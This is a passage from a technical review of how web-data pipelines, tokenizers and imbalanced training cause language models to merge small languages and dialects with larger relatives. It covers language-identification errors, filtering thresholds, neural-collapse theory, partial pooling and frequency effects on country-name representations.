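The figures in the last column are rough for Gilaki and Moroccan Arabic, because the speakers found only 42 and 35 genuine documents. The precision figures are much more reliable. Even after filtering, about 96% of the text labelled Moroccan Arabic was something else. Penedo and colleagues attribute this to the language identifier's training data, which represents Moroccan Arabic poorly.

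### Web text and close relatives

Language identifiers scored much lower on web text in 2026 tests than on earlier benchmarks. *CommonLID* collected 373,230 lines from the web in 109 varieties, with labels from native speakers. On the languages it has labels for, GlotLID had a macro F1 of 96.5 on professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web text. The two sets cover different languages, which may explain part of the drop. On the other hand, *CommonLID* used existing identifiers to find candidate pages, so it leaves out text that all of them miss. GlotLID mislabelled the title of a piano quartet by Fauré as Afrikaans and an English reference to a boxing website as Scots. English pages contain many such fragments, so even a low rate of these errors would put a lot of English into small collections.

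Fedorova and colleagues focused on closely related languages and written standards. Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian differ in writing in details such as the word for milk, which is *mleko* in Serbian and *mlijeko* in Croatian and Bosnian. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and the less common Nynorsk. In the table, the South Slavic figures come from 2,600 sentences of parliamentary debate and the Norwegian ones from a collection of clean sentences.

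| Variety | OpenLID-v3 precision | OpenLID-v3 recall | GlotLID precision | GlotLID recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | 11.6% | 47.7% | 9.6% | 43.8% |
| Croatian | 87.5% | 79.2% | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 95.0% | 53.8% | 97.1% | 31.6% |
| Bokmål | 88.7% | 87.0% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| Nynorsk | 89.7% | 84.6% | 96.6% | 81.3% |

OpenLID-v3 labelled about 630 of the debate sentences Bosnian, but only 73 of them came from Bosnian speakers. Here sentences in the larger languages were labelled as the smaller one, perhaps because Bosnian accepts both Croatian and Serbian forms, including the future tense of each. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since about 20% of the mislabelled sentences in a sample the researchers examined contained nothing that could distinguish the languages. The test also labelled sentences by the parliament in which they were spoken, so a few speakers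 of a minority language have the wrong label.

GlotLID's errors in Norwegian go towards Bokmål, the larger variety. It rarely labels other text as Nynorsk, but it misses nearly a fifth of the Nynorsk, and its most likely mistake is to label Nynorsk as Bokmål. It did better on the translated sentences of a standard benchmark, where it found 97.5% of the Nynorsk. Some of the apparent errors are sentences that are valid in both standards.

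Only GlotLID has a label for Montenegrin, so OpenLID has to classify Montenegrin texts as another language. GlotLID also mislabels a few texts in other languages as Montenegrin. Fedorova and colleagues link these errors to the overrepresentation of poetry in the training data, since the mislabelled texts share poetry's repetitive conjunctions and unusual syntax.

Developers can raise precision by keeping only the pages that two identifiers label alike, as HPLT 4.0 did with OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID. Small varieties lose the most text this way. On texts by Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users, the two programs never agreed on the right language, so the rule would discard everything. In another test, it removed 45% of the Venetian text. Foroutan and colleagues found that their own identifier and GlotLID agreed on about 90% of FineWeb2 documents in 1,396 well-resourced languages, but on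 only 59% in 273 poorly resourced ones. Nobody had labelled these documents by hand, so the figures don't show which program was right.

### What the filters discard

A correctly labelled page can still be removed if the language identifier gives its label too low a probability. mC4 includes only pages whose label had a probability above 0.7. That rule would drop a Nynorsk page that scored 0.50 for Nynorsk and 0.45 for Bokmål, even though the correct label scored highest. FineWeb2 uses a separate threshold for each label, set one standard deviation below the median score of that label's pages, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. Even the minimum threshold of 0.3 removed 64% of the pages labelled Swahili.

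Deduplication is probably a smaller danger. FineWeb2 compares the five-word sequences in pages that share a label and keeps one page from each group of near-copies. If J is the number of sequences that two pages share, divided by the number that appear in either, its settings detect the pair with probability

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴.

Suppose a website publishes a report in two varieties and the language identifier gives both the same label. If every twentieth word differs, their Jaccard similarity J is 15/25, or 0.6, and the chance of treating them as copies is about 21%. If every tenth word differs, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Only varieties with nearly identical texts run much risk at this step.

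The quality filters that follow are more likely to remove informal writing. They require at least 50 words, at least two of the language's most common words, and typical values for features such as word length and the share of lines that end in punctuation. Penedo and colleagues derived most of the language-specific limits from Wikipedia, which uses the standard variety. A short forum post in dialect, with its own spellings of common words and little punctuation, could fail several of these rules at once. Across the nine test languages, the three groups of filters that the researchers chose removed an average of 26%, 40% and 47% of the data, but these figures don't separate dialect from junk.

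Errors in the reference text can also let the wrong pages through. FineWeb2 at first had two terabytes of text labelled Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers, but most of it was English and German. Dagbani's Wikipedia contains English articles that editors had copied for later translation, so the list of common Dagbani words included English ones. After the researchers cleaned the Wikipedia text, the filter removed more than 99% of the text labelled Dagbani.

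Some language identifiers now have a label for text that is not language, such as computer code, and they can mistakenly give it to colloquial writing. Fedorova and colleagues examined 50 Croatian texts that had received none of the three South Slavic labels and found that 64% had the run-on sentences and loose syntax of speech. They warn that the demand for clean standard text may lead developers to lose data in non-standard varieties.

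Developers sometimes merge labels on purpose. The language identifier OpenLID-v3 has one label for eight varieties of Arabic, one for the Persian of Iran and Afghanistan, and one for Bambara and Dyula, two West African languages whose speakers understand one another. Merging the labels avoids mistaking one variety for another, and no text is lost. But a developer who uses these labels can't tell how much Egyptian or Tunisian Arabic a dataset contains, and so can't add more of either.

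### Splitting words into tokens

Before training, a tokenizer cuts the remaining text into tokens. The usual method, byte pair encoding, starts with very small units and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until its vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words in well-documented languages become single tokens, while rare words stay in fragments. Platzgummer and colleagues describe a tokenizer that splits the English word "tokenization" into "token" and "ization", but cuts its Irish equivalent, *ionchomharthú*, into *ion*, *cho*, *m*, *hart* and *hú*, which don't match the parts of the word.

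Penedo and colleagues measured tokens per word on Wikipedia text. Llama 3's tokenizer uses 1.40 tokens per word for English, 2.07 for Swahili and 10.11 for Telugu, an Indian language with its own script. Gemma's tokenizer, whose vocabulary is twice as large, uses only 3.51 for Telugu, so the count depends on the vocabulary as well as the language. These counts are for standard text, and a dialect spelling such as South Tyrolean *versteasch*, for standard German *verstehst* ("you understand"), will probably split into more tokens than the standard form.

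Extra tokens make each request more expensive and use up more of the limited text a model can consider at once. They may also lower the quality of the answers. Platzgummer and colleagues cite research in which models did worse on related varieties when the tokenizer split more of their words. This is a correlation, and such varieties usually have less training text too, so the tokenizer may explain only part of the gap.

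### What researchers have measured in trained models

Researchers have measured most of these losses in the data, by checking labels or counting tokens, and have much less evidence of how the losses affect a model. Penedo and colleagues trained separate models of 1.46 billion parameters for nine languages, including Arabic, French, Swahili and Telugu, and compared versions with and without each step of the pipeline. For Arabic, filtering raised the average benchmark score from 22.1% to 24.2%. For Swahili, dropping the 64% of pages with the lowest confidence raised it from 8.8% to 10.9%. So removing doubtful text can help even a language that has fairly little text.

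However, all nine languages have millions of speakers, and a benchmark in the standard variety would not lower a filter's score for discarding dialect. Each model trained on a single language, so the experiment could not show whether a model merges two languages. For the smallest languages, the researchers checked the word-list filter only by having people read its output.

The claim that bad labels cause merging is therefore an inference. A language model is normally trained on the text of a page and not its label, so a Serbian page in the Bosnian collection still teaches the model Serbian if the developer trains on everything. The label matters when developers use it to choose languages, set filters or give a rare language more weight. If a developer repeated the collection from the worked example ten times to strengthen B, the model would be trained on 9,000 pages of B and 100,000 pages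 of A.

Wrong labels can distort research on merging too. *MC²* (2023), a study of web collections for minority languages of China, describes an experiment that trains a model on language A to see whether its abilities carry over to language B. If the collection for A contains a lot of B, the result means little. To test the pipeline directly, researchers could train the same small model twice on the same crawl, once with automatic labels and filters and once with labels that native speakers had corrected. They could then compare how often each model mistakes B for A.

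## Why does training on unbalanced data merge rare categories?

Small languages would be rare in training data even with perfect labels and filters, and rarity alone can lead a network to merge them. One explanation is that networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones, so training may end before they learn the fine ones. Another is that a network's last layer can end up with the same vector for several rare categories. Merging may also be the best guess when there is little evidence. The proofs and experiments behind these explanations mostly concern small or simplified networks, so applying them to a large language model is an inference.

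### Broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network that learns which properties belong to which items. The input x identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output ŷ gives a predicted strength for each property, such as "can fly". Two matrices of weights connect them:

ŷ = W₂W₁x.

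After each example, training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and true properties. The network is linear, so its two layers can represent only what a single layer could. But two layers learn differently from one, and the equations that describe this learning are simple enough to solve exactly.

The order of learning depends on the input-output correlation matrix,

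C = average of y xᵀ over all training examples,

where y lists the true properties of the item. C has a row for each property and a column for each item. The entry for "can fly" and "canary" is the share of all examples that show a flying canary.

Singular value decomposition splits C into modes. Each mode links a contrast between items to the properties that go with it, and its singular value s measures how strongly the data support that contrast. If the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode separates the animals from the plants by whether they can move. Weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

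If the weights start close to zero, the network shows almost no sign of a mode for a while and then learns it quickly. The time this takes is

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε),

where ε is the mode's tiny initial strength and τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The logarithm changes little from mode to mode, so learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the singular value. A network with only one layer learns all its modes at about the same time.

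Broad distinctions have larger singular values because they are reflected in more items and properties, so the network learns them first. It separates animals from plants, then birds from fish, and finally individual species. Saxe and colleagues proved that this progressive differentiation occurs whenever the data have a tree-like structure, as language families roughly do.

Before the network learns the finer modes, it makes systematic errors. At one stage it predicts that a salmon can fly, because it has learned to separate animals from plants but not yet fish from birds. This prediction rises, then falls back to zero as training continues. Saxe and colleagues showed that a one-layer network never makes this kind of error.

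The theory also defines a prototype exactly. The pattern of properties in each mode is an average of the items' properties, weighted toward the most typical items. For the mode that separates birds from fish, that pattern is the prototype of a bird.

### Two rare siblings

The same mathematics shows what rarity does to two close relatives. Suppose that languages A and B are each the subject of a share p of the training examples. They have one property in common, and each has one property that the other lacks. The part of C that concerns them is:

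| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared property | p | p |
| Property of A only | p | 0 |
| Property of B only | 0 | p |

The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of CᵀC. CᵀC has 2p² in both diagonal cells and p² in both off-diagonal cells, so its eigenvalues are 3p² and p². The mode that A and B share therefore has strength √3·p, and the mode that separates them has strength p.

The separating mode takes about √3, or 1.7, times as long to learn as the shared one. After the network learns the shared mode and before it learns the separating one, it gives the same answer for both languages. It predicts the shared property at full strength and each distinctive property at half strength, which is the average of A and B. Only the separating mode removes the wrong distinctive property for each language and raises the right one to full strength.

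Rarity leaves the ratio of 1.7 unchanged but lengthens the time needed to learn both modes. If p falls from one example in 100 to one in 10,000, the network takes about 100 times as long to learn each mode and treats A and B as identical for about 100 times as long. If training ends during that period, the finished network merges A and B.

This calculation extends the exact solution of Saxe and colleagues, which assumes evenly distributed inputs, to a training set made uneven by a few rare languages. The extension is most reliable early in training, because the term that corrects for uneven inputs contains the product W₂W₁, which is close to zero while the weights are small.

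A small language and a large related one are a more extreme case. Suppose that A, the large language, appears 100 times as often as B. The two singular values are then roughly 1.41 times A's frequency and 1.22 times B's, so the separating mode takes about 115 times as long to learn as the first one. The first mode reflects almost only A. The best prediction it allows for B has the shared property and A's distinctive property at half strength, and B's own distinctive property at zero. These numbers are approximate because the inputs are uneven even within the pair, but the merging goes in the direction that paired questions are designed to detect, with B getting A's properties and A getting almost none of B's.

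New facts spread in the same way. If someone teaches the trained network a new property of item i, it applies that property to item j with strength

hᵢ · hⱼ / |hᵢ|²,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for the two items in the middle of the network. While two equally rare siblings have identical activations, the strength is 1, so every new fact about A becomes a fact about B. After the network has learned the separating mode, the strength falls to about 0.27.

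Some groups may be too small to learn however long training lasts. Saxe and colleagues considered a category whose features are typical of its members but also occur elsewhere by chance. The network learns nothing about it unless

[(a − b)² / (b(1 − b))] × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂) > 1,

where a is the probability of a typical feature inside the category and b its probability elsewhere. The category has K₁ of the N₁ items and K₂ of the N₂ features.

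If the items are documents, the formula gives a rough estimate of how much text a group needs. Suppose there are 1,000 documents and 1,600 features, and a typical feature occurs in 60% of the group's documents and 20% of the others. The first factor is then 1. A group with 40 documents and 40 typical features scores 1.26, so the network can learn it. A group with 30 documents and the same number of typical features scores 0.95, so the network can't. Adding 3,000 documents about other groups would lower the first group's score to 0.63, and the network could no longer learn it even though all 40 of its documents are still in the data.

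### Tests on next-token prediction

A language model predicts tokens instead of lists of properties, and its loss is the cross-entropy, −log of the probability it gave to the right token. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) found in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* that the same order of learning holds for a simplified version of this task. The order depends on a matrix that has a row for each word and a column for each context, and records which words ever follow which contexts. A mode of this matrix with singular value σ appears at a time proportional to 1/σ.

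They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". By the 20th pass through the data, it had learned which words name animals and which name plants. It learned narrower classes, such as organisms that live in water, only between the 40th and the 200th pass.

Their experiment on unbalanced data comes closest to the case of small languages. Two common classes each appeared in many contexts, and two rare classes each appeared in one. At first the model gave every input the label of the most frequent class. By step 13 it had begun to separate the two common classes. It started to recognise the rare ones around step 30, and it stopped confusing them with each other only around step 55.

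The matrix records whether a word follows a context, not how often. This suggests that a greater variety of sentences about a rare group helps, and that extra copies of one sentence may add little. This is tentative because the analysis makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the model has at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, which real models don't have, and that its activations can take any value. The proof about timing also uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, although the experiments showed the same order with both.

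*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) tested the order of learning on an invented grammar. Every sentence contained one word from each of four categories, in a fixed sequence. Each of the last three categories was split into halves, and the last two were split again into quarters. A word from one quarter of the third category could be followed only by words from the matching quarter of the fourth.

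The researchers trained 100 small transformers on this grammar. On average, the models learned the four categories first, then the halves, then the quarters. In a separate run, saved every 1,000 steps, the categories were distinct by step 24,000, the halves by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000. Early in training, one model ranked all 40 words of the last category above every other word, but it mixed the ten permitted words with the 30 forbidden ones, although it had never seen a forbidden combination. The order of learning did not change when the researchers rearranged the first three categories.

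A model makes similar errors when it knows a text is South Slavic but treats Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian as interchangeable. However, all the quarters in the grammar were equally common, so the experiment shows the order of learning but not the effect of rarity. The models were also tiny, with one layer and four numbers per token.

Progressive differentiation explains merging in a finished model only if training ended before the model learned the distinction. A large model is trained on an enormous number of examples, but few of them may be about a given dialect. Researchers could test this explanation on an open model whose developers saved versions throughout training. If it is right, the model's answers about B should at first match its answers about A and then diverge, and they should diverge later for rarer groups.

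### Rare categories with the same vector

A network that sorts inputs into categories has one vector w for each category in its last layer. The earlier layers turn an input into activations h, and the probability of category k is

p(k) = exp(wₖ · h) / Σ exp(wⱼ · h),

where the sum runs over all categories. The ratio between the probabilities of B and C is therefore exp((w_B − w_C) · h). If w_B and w_C are identical, the ratio is 1 for every input, so the network gives B and C equal probabilities whatever it receives.

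Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, found that training can lead to exactly this state, which they called minority collapse. Their layer-peeled model keeps the last layer of a network and replaces all the others with a simple assumption, that training can set the activations h of each example to any values. Training then minimises the average cross-entropy under two limits:

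average of |wₖ|² over the categories ≤ E_W,

average of |h|² over the examples, taken first within each category and then across categories, ≤ E_H.

The limits stand for weight decay, a penalty that developers use to keep parameters small.

When all categories are equally common, the best solution spreads their vectors as far apart as possible, at equal angles. When some categories are common and others rare, the angles between the rare ones shrink as the imbalance ratio R grows, where R is the number of examples in a common category divided by the number in a rare one. Past a threshold R₀, the rare categories all have the same vector. This happens because vector lengths are limited and the common categories account for most of the average loss, so the best solution keeps the common categories apart and merges the rare ones, which adds little to the loss.

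Fang and colleagues found the threshold by solving the model numerically. They proved only that the vectors of the rare categories converge as R goes to infinity. They also tested the prediction in real networks by training image classifiers on sets of ten categories, such as photographs of animals and vehicles, with fewer images in three, five or seven of them. The angles between the rare categories' vectors fell to zero at almost exactly the predicted value of R.

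In another test, they added images only to the common categories and kept the same five or six images for each rare one. At R = 1000, accuracy on the rare categories fell. The calculation with 4,000 documents showed the same danger, but this result comes from a different part of the theory.

### How much imbalance it takes

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived the exact threshold for a closely related model. The rare categories collapse when

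√n < λN,

where n is the number of examples in each rare category, N is the total number of examples and λ is the strength of the regularisation, the penalty on large weights and activations. In terms of the ratio, this is

R ≥ (1/k_A) × [1/(λ√n) − k_B],

where k_A and k_B are the numbers of common and rare categories.

With five common and five rare categories, 100 examples in each rare category and λ = 0.005, the formula gives a collapse threshold of (20 − 5)/5 = 3. Hong and Ling confirmed this by training an image classifier on 100 images of each rare category and increasing the number of images in each common one. The rare categories collapsed at about 300 images per common category. The ratio at which collapse begins depends on the strength of the penalty and the absolute number of examples.

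Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, extended the threshold to data in which every category has its own frequency. Their model allows no negative activations, and a category collapses if its number of examples is at most

N² λ² K/(K − 1),

where K is the number of categories. By this rule, a long tail collapses from the bottom up, and every category below the line gets the same vector.

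Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) proved in *Imbalance Trouble* that no finite imbalance causes collapse if the penalty is weak enough. Training then reaches a solution in which the right category scores higher than every other by the same margin, whether it is common or rare. The network therefore classifies every training example correctly, which it could not do if two categories shared a vector.

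This is consistent with Hong and Ling's formula. If λN is below 1, even a category with a single example satisfies √n > λN and stays distinct. The disagreement is therefore about which setting resembles real training. Developers usually train neural networks with some weight decay, but they often weaken it or train until the loss is close to zero.

Both groups found that imbalance does harm even when the categories don't collapse. In Thrampoulidis and colleagues' experiments on images, networks approached the even solution more slowly when the data were more unbalanced. Hong and Ling showed that if λN and the ratio are both fixed, the effect of imbalance fades as the dataset grows, but only at a rate of 1/log N. Going from a million examples to a trillion would roughly halve the effect.

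Developers can also give rare categories more weight. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, proved that weighting each example by the inverse of its category's frequency restores the even spacing. This doesn't separate categories with no examples, which in their analysis all end up with the same vector, at right angles to the vectors of the others. Reweighting could therefore help a small language whose text is in the collection, but not one that filters have removed completely. It would also increase the influence of any wrongly labelled text in the small language's data.

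### From classifiers to language models

Language models resemble these classifiers in their last layer, which has one vector for each token and turns scores into probabilities with the same formula. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* proves that a similar collapse can occur in contrastive learning, which teaches a network to place similar examples close together.

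According to that 2026 proof, when one category is common enough, all the rare ones end up at a single point directly opposite it.

The loss puts rare tokens at a disadvantage. At every step, training pulls the vector of the right token towards the current activations and pushes the vectors of the wrong tokens away, in proportion to the probability the model gave them. A rare token is almost always a wrong answer, so most of its updates are pushes. Rare tokens also receive similar pushes, which would tend to make their vectors alike.

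*Stop Jostling* (2026) examined this effect in an 800,000-parameter model that predicts single characters. The model was trained on Shakespeare and a simulated small language, which made up 2% of the data, about the share of French in GPT-3's training text. For every token of the small language, the study's ratio of gradient sizes was below 1, which the paper interprets as a strong effect of the pushes.

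Larger models offer only indirect evidence. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measured neural collapse in hundreds of language models and found that it increased with model size and length of training, and that models with more of it generalised better. In neural collapse, which appears with balanced data, the activations in each category cluster tightly and the categories move evenly apart. Since neural collapse is almost the opposite of minority collapse, the result doesn't show whether rare tokens end up with the same vector.

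A more direct test would compare the vectors themselves. *To See the Unseen* (2026) does this for the 99 tokens that Google deliberately left unused in the vocabulary of its Gemma 3 models, with 100 ordinary tokens for comparison. These unused tokens are like the categories without examples in Li, Xiao and colleagues' proof. Researchers could do the same for tokens that occur mainly in the names or words of small peoples.

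Even if rare tokens do collapse, there are several reasons why this may not explain the merging of peoples and languages:

- The categories are tokens, not groups. A tokenizer usually splits a rare name or dialect word into pieces, and the pieces may be common in other words.
- Most of the proofs need about as many dimensions as categories. Gemma 3 has 262,144 tokens and between 1,152 and 5,376 dimensions.
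- An image has one right label, but many different tokens can follow the same text.
- Minority collapse merges rare categories with one another. The usual error with small languages and dialects is to mistake them for a common relative.

Minority collapse could explain why a model gives the same vague description of two unrelated small peoples, but it doesn't predict that a model's Galician will turn into Portuguese.

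### When merging is the best guess

Suppose a model has seen one report about a custom of people B and thousands about its relatives. Ignoring the relatives would be a mistake, because a single report may be wrong or unusual. The best estimate combines the two sources:

estimate = w × (average of the reports about B) + (1 − w) × (average of the family),

where the weight on B's own data is

w = V(between) / (V(between) + V(noise)/n).

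V(between) is the variance of the true values across the groups in the family, V(noise) is the variance of individual reports around the true value, and n is the number of reports about B. This is the Bayesian estimate when both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, and statisticians call it partial pooling.

With a between-group variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, the weight is n/(n + 4):

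| Reports about B | Weight on B's own data | Expected squared error with pooling | Without pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

If funerals in the family last five days on average and the only report about B gives seven, the pooled estimate for B is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.4 days. With 100 reports averaging seven days, the estimate is 6.9 days. Pooling reduces the error fivefold with one report but makes little difference with 100.

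The gain seems to hold for grammar too. In Wang, Ng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 did much better when it had the language's other known features and the values from nearby languages. A model that borrows from related languages can therefore be more accurate overall than one that doesn't.

But the best estimate for each group understates the differences between groups. With one report per group, the estimates have a variance of only 0.2, although the true values have a variance of 1. A researcher who compared these variances would correctly conclude that the model merges the groups, even though no other method could do better on average with the same reports. Paired questions have a similar bias because they cover only cases where A and B differ, and borrowing from A fails in those cases. To judge whether a model borrows too much, researchers also need questions on which A and B agree, in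 the proportion in which they occur.

### When pooling turns into error

Pooling lowers the average error across many groups but raises the error for an unusual one. With a single report on B, pooling reduces the error for B only if B's true value is within about 2.4 units of the family average. Beyond that, the pull towards the average adds more error than it removes by reducing noise. Pooling therefore hurts the most distinctive members of a family, such as Bulgarian, a Slavic language that has lost its noun cases.

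The average can also be wrong. The formula counts each group in the family once, but a model trained on raw text may weight each group by how much people have written about it. Suppose funerals last four days in A and seven days in B, C and D. The average over groups is 6.25 days, but if 97% of the text is about A, the average over the text is 4.09 days. With one report of seven days about B, the estimate for B is 6.4 days using the group average and 4.7 using the text average. A model that uses the text average pools B towards A instead of towards the family, which is the one-sided error that defines a prototype.

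A model can also underestimate how much groups differ. If it estimates the between-group variance as 0.1 when the true value is 1, the weight on B's own data after 100 reports is 0.71 instead of 0.96. This error might come from sources that describe a family through a single state or standard variety. More text about B would then help more slowly than it should.

A best guess becomes an error when the model states it as a fact. If nine out of ten related languages put the verb last, "probably verb-final" is a sensible answer about an undocumented relative, but leaving out "probably" misleads the reader one time in ten. Forcing the model to choose one answer makes this worse, as happened when Gemini had to give each Costa Rican voter a single label.

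The argument assumes, without explaining how, that training brings the model's answers close to the Bayesian estimate. Progressive differentiation suggests one way. If training stops early, the network has learned only the modes with strong support, so it answers from the shared pattern where support is weak. Weight decay has a similar effect. In Hong and Ling's analysis, it acts as a penalty on the sum of the singular values of the network's predictions, and this penalty removes weakly supported distinctions entirely.

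### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What a rare group merges with | Effect of more training on the same text | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad distinctions come first | Its close relatives, mainly the commonest | Separates the groups | Longer training, or more weight on rare text |
| Minority collapse | Other rare groups, related or not | None, since collapse is the best solution under the penalty | Weaker weight decay, or more weight on rare text |
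| Pooling | The average of its family | None, since the same text adds no evidence | New text about the group |

A researcher could run the comparison on an invented family of languages, one common and several rare, and independently vary the length of training, the weight decay and the number of distinct sentences. Real languages are less suitable because the data for rare ones usually has other problems, such as covering few topics or being mislabeled.

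These explanations all concern what a network learns, which may be only part of the problem. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, models stored most rare Wikipedia facts but often could not recall them. For groups with a reasonable presence on Wikipedia, frequent facts displacing rare ones when the model answers may matter more than distinctions it never learned. Interference between features that share the same dimensions may blur groups further. The theories of unbalanced training are more likely to apply to peoples and dialects with very little text of any kind.

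## How does a group's frequency affect what a model represents and recalls?

When a model has rarely seen a people's name, its representation of that name may be hard to tell from its representations of similar names. Even if the representations are distinct, the model may give an answer that is true of a larger group, because it has seen that answer far more often in similar sentences. Researchers have studied representation mainly through country names, which are easy to count in training text. To study competition between answers, they have mainly used invented facts, whose frequency they can set exactly.

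### How spread and separation are measured

A word's contextual embedding is the list of activations that a model computes for it in a particular sentence. "Ghana" has one embedding in a sentence about football and a slightly different one in a sentence about cocoa, so a word's embeddings form a cloud of points.

*Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) measured these clouds in BERT, Google's 2018 model trained to fill in missing words. It measured a cloud's spread by the radius of the smallest ball that contains it. To measure separation, it used an identity probe, trained on one embedding for each of 1,000 words and then tested on identifying which word a new embedding belongs to.

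Words that occurred more often in BERT's training text had more spread-out clouds, with a correlation of 0.63 between a cloud's radius and the logarithm of the word's frequency. The probe mislabelled 40% of the words that occurred more than 10 million times, but only 3% of those that occurred 100 to 1,000 times. Rare words were easier to identify partly because common words tend to have many meanings. But the probe chose among 1,000 random words, so it seldom had to distinguish two rare names of the same kind.

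### Country names in BERT

Zhou and colleagues counted how many other country names had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a given country's name. The average was 5 for North American countries and 31 for South American ones. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) followed this up with tests of tokenization, similarity and prediction.

BERT's vocabulary had one token each for the names of 134 of the 193 United Nations member states, and it split the other names into pieces, such as "And" and "orra" for Andorra. Frequency in the training text explained 38% of the variation in the number of pieces. Among cities with single-word names and more than 100,000 people, the vocabulary contained the names of 53 of 64 in the United Kingdom but only one of 89 in Nigeria, Lagos.

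Among the countries with a token of their own, the rarest tenth had an average similarity of 0.610 to one another, compared with 0.582 for the most frequent tenth. France had a similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59. These differences remained when every name appeared in the same sentences, but frequency explained only about 8% of the variation in how similar a country was to the others.

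For the prediction test, the researchers hid the country's name in 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of the 134 countries. BERT correctly guessed the name in 42% of sentences about the quarter of countries with the largest economies and 26% of those about the quarter with the smallest. The ten countries it guessed most often made up 25% of its guesses and the ten it guessed least often made up 2%, although each group was the right answer in about 7% of the sentences. To complete "The poorest country in the world is", BERT suggested China, India and Brazil.

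A country's frequency in the training text correlated with its gross domestic product (GDP) at 0.82. BERT's errors therefore fell mostly on countries with small economies. GDP is a total, so it reflects population as well as wealth.

More training text did not close the gap. Multilingual BERT restored 29% of the names in the top quarter and 15% in the bottom quarter. RoBERTa, a later model trained on far more text, restored 39% and 14%. The researchers also continued BERT's training with 1,000 sentences about each of 20 randomly chosen countries. Accuracy rose from 31.8% to 44.6% for those countries and fell from 31.6% to 28.9% for the rest. If every country counts equally, overall accuracy fell by about 0.4 points. The 20 countries' share of BERT's guesses rose from 18% to 44%, so much of the gain came from BERT guessing them more often.

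### Why raw similarity scores mislead

Cosine similarity depends on a word's frequency as well as its meaning. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs of sentences that contain the same word and compares judgments of whether it has the same meaning in both. For the most frequent words, people judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of the pairs, while applying the best cosine similarity threshold gave that result in only 25%.

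The spread of the clouds can produce this effect. If the embeddings of A and B scatter independently around centres c(A) and c(B), with average squared distances s²(A) and s²(B) from them, the average cosine similarity is roughly

c(A) · c(B) / √[(|c(A)|² + s²(A)) (|c(B)|² + s²(B))].

Suppose a pair of rare names and a pair of frequent names each have centres of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8. If s² is 0.1 for the rare names and 0.5 for the frequent ones, the average similarity is 0.73 for the rare pair and 0.53 for the frequent pair. The frequent pair looks more distinct even though its clouds overlap more. The distance between centres is 2 times the typical distance from an embedding to its own centre for the rare pair, but only 0.9 times for the frequent pair.

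A gap such as 0.610 against 0.582 could therefore come from spread alone, so it doesn't show that BERT confuses the rare countries. The prediction test does show that BERT names them less often. Adding frequency to a formula that predicts human ratings from cosine similarity raised the variation explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%. A better test is to train a classifier to tell the two names apart and try it on new sentences in which only the name differs.

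### What later models show

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted how often the names of 215 countries and territories appear in the training data of OLMo-2-13B and found that a few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, while most appear far less often.

How often a group appears in training text affects a model's default output. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities that models gave to countries after prompts such as "I live in" with the number of English speakers in each country. GPT-2 gave Canada nine times the probability of Pakistan, although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Every model tested gave Nigeria, Pakistan, Eswatini, Uganda and Madagascar less than a third of the probability that would match their share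 of English speakers. The models' probabilities closely matched how often each country appeared in the training text, which did not mention countries in proportion to their English speakers.

Models' internal representations seem to distinguish entities fairly well. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examined models from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. In Llama-2-7B, the embeddings of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed in the input layer but clearly separated by the eighth layer. Linear classifiers that had to name the person, place or organisation behind an embedding reached an F1 of about 0.9. Models did worse when one thing had very different names. For the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, Llama-2-7B scored 0.5. A people known as Hani in one country and Akha in another could cause the same difficulty.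 The study left out anything with fewer than five mentions in its data, which probably excludes many small peoples.

A model may distinguish two names without connecting each one to the right facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they looked for a linear map

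o ≈ Ws + b,

which turns the model's activations s for the subject (France) into its activations o for the object (Paris). They tested a map by using it to change the answer, for example by editing the activations for Miles Davis so that the model says he plays the guitar.

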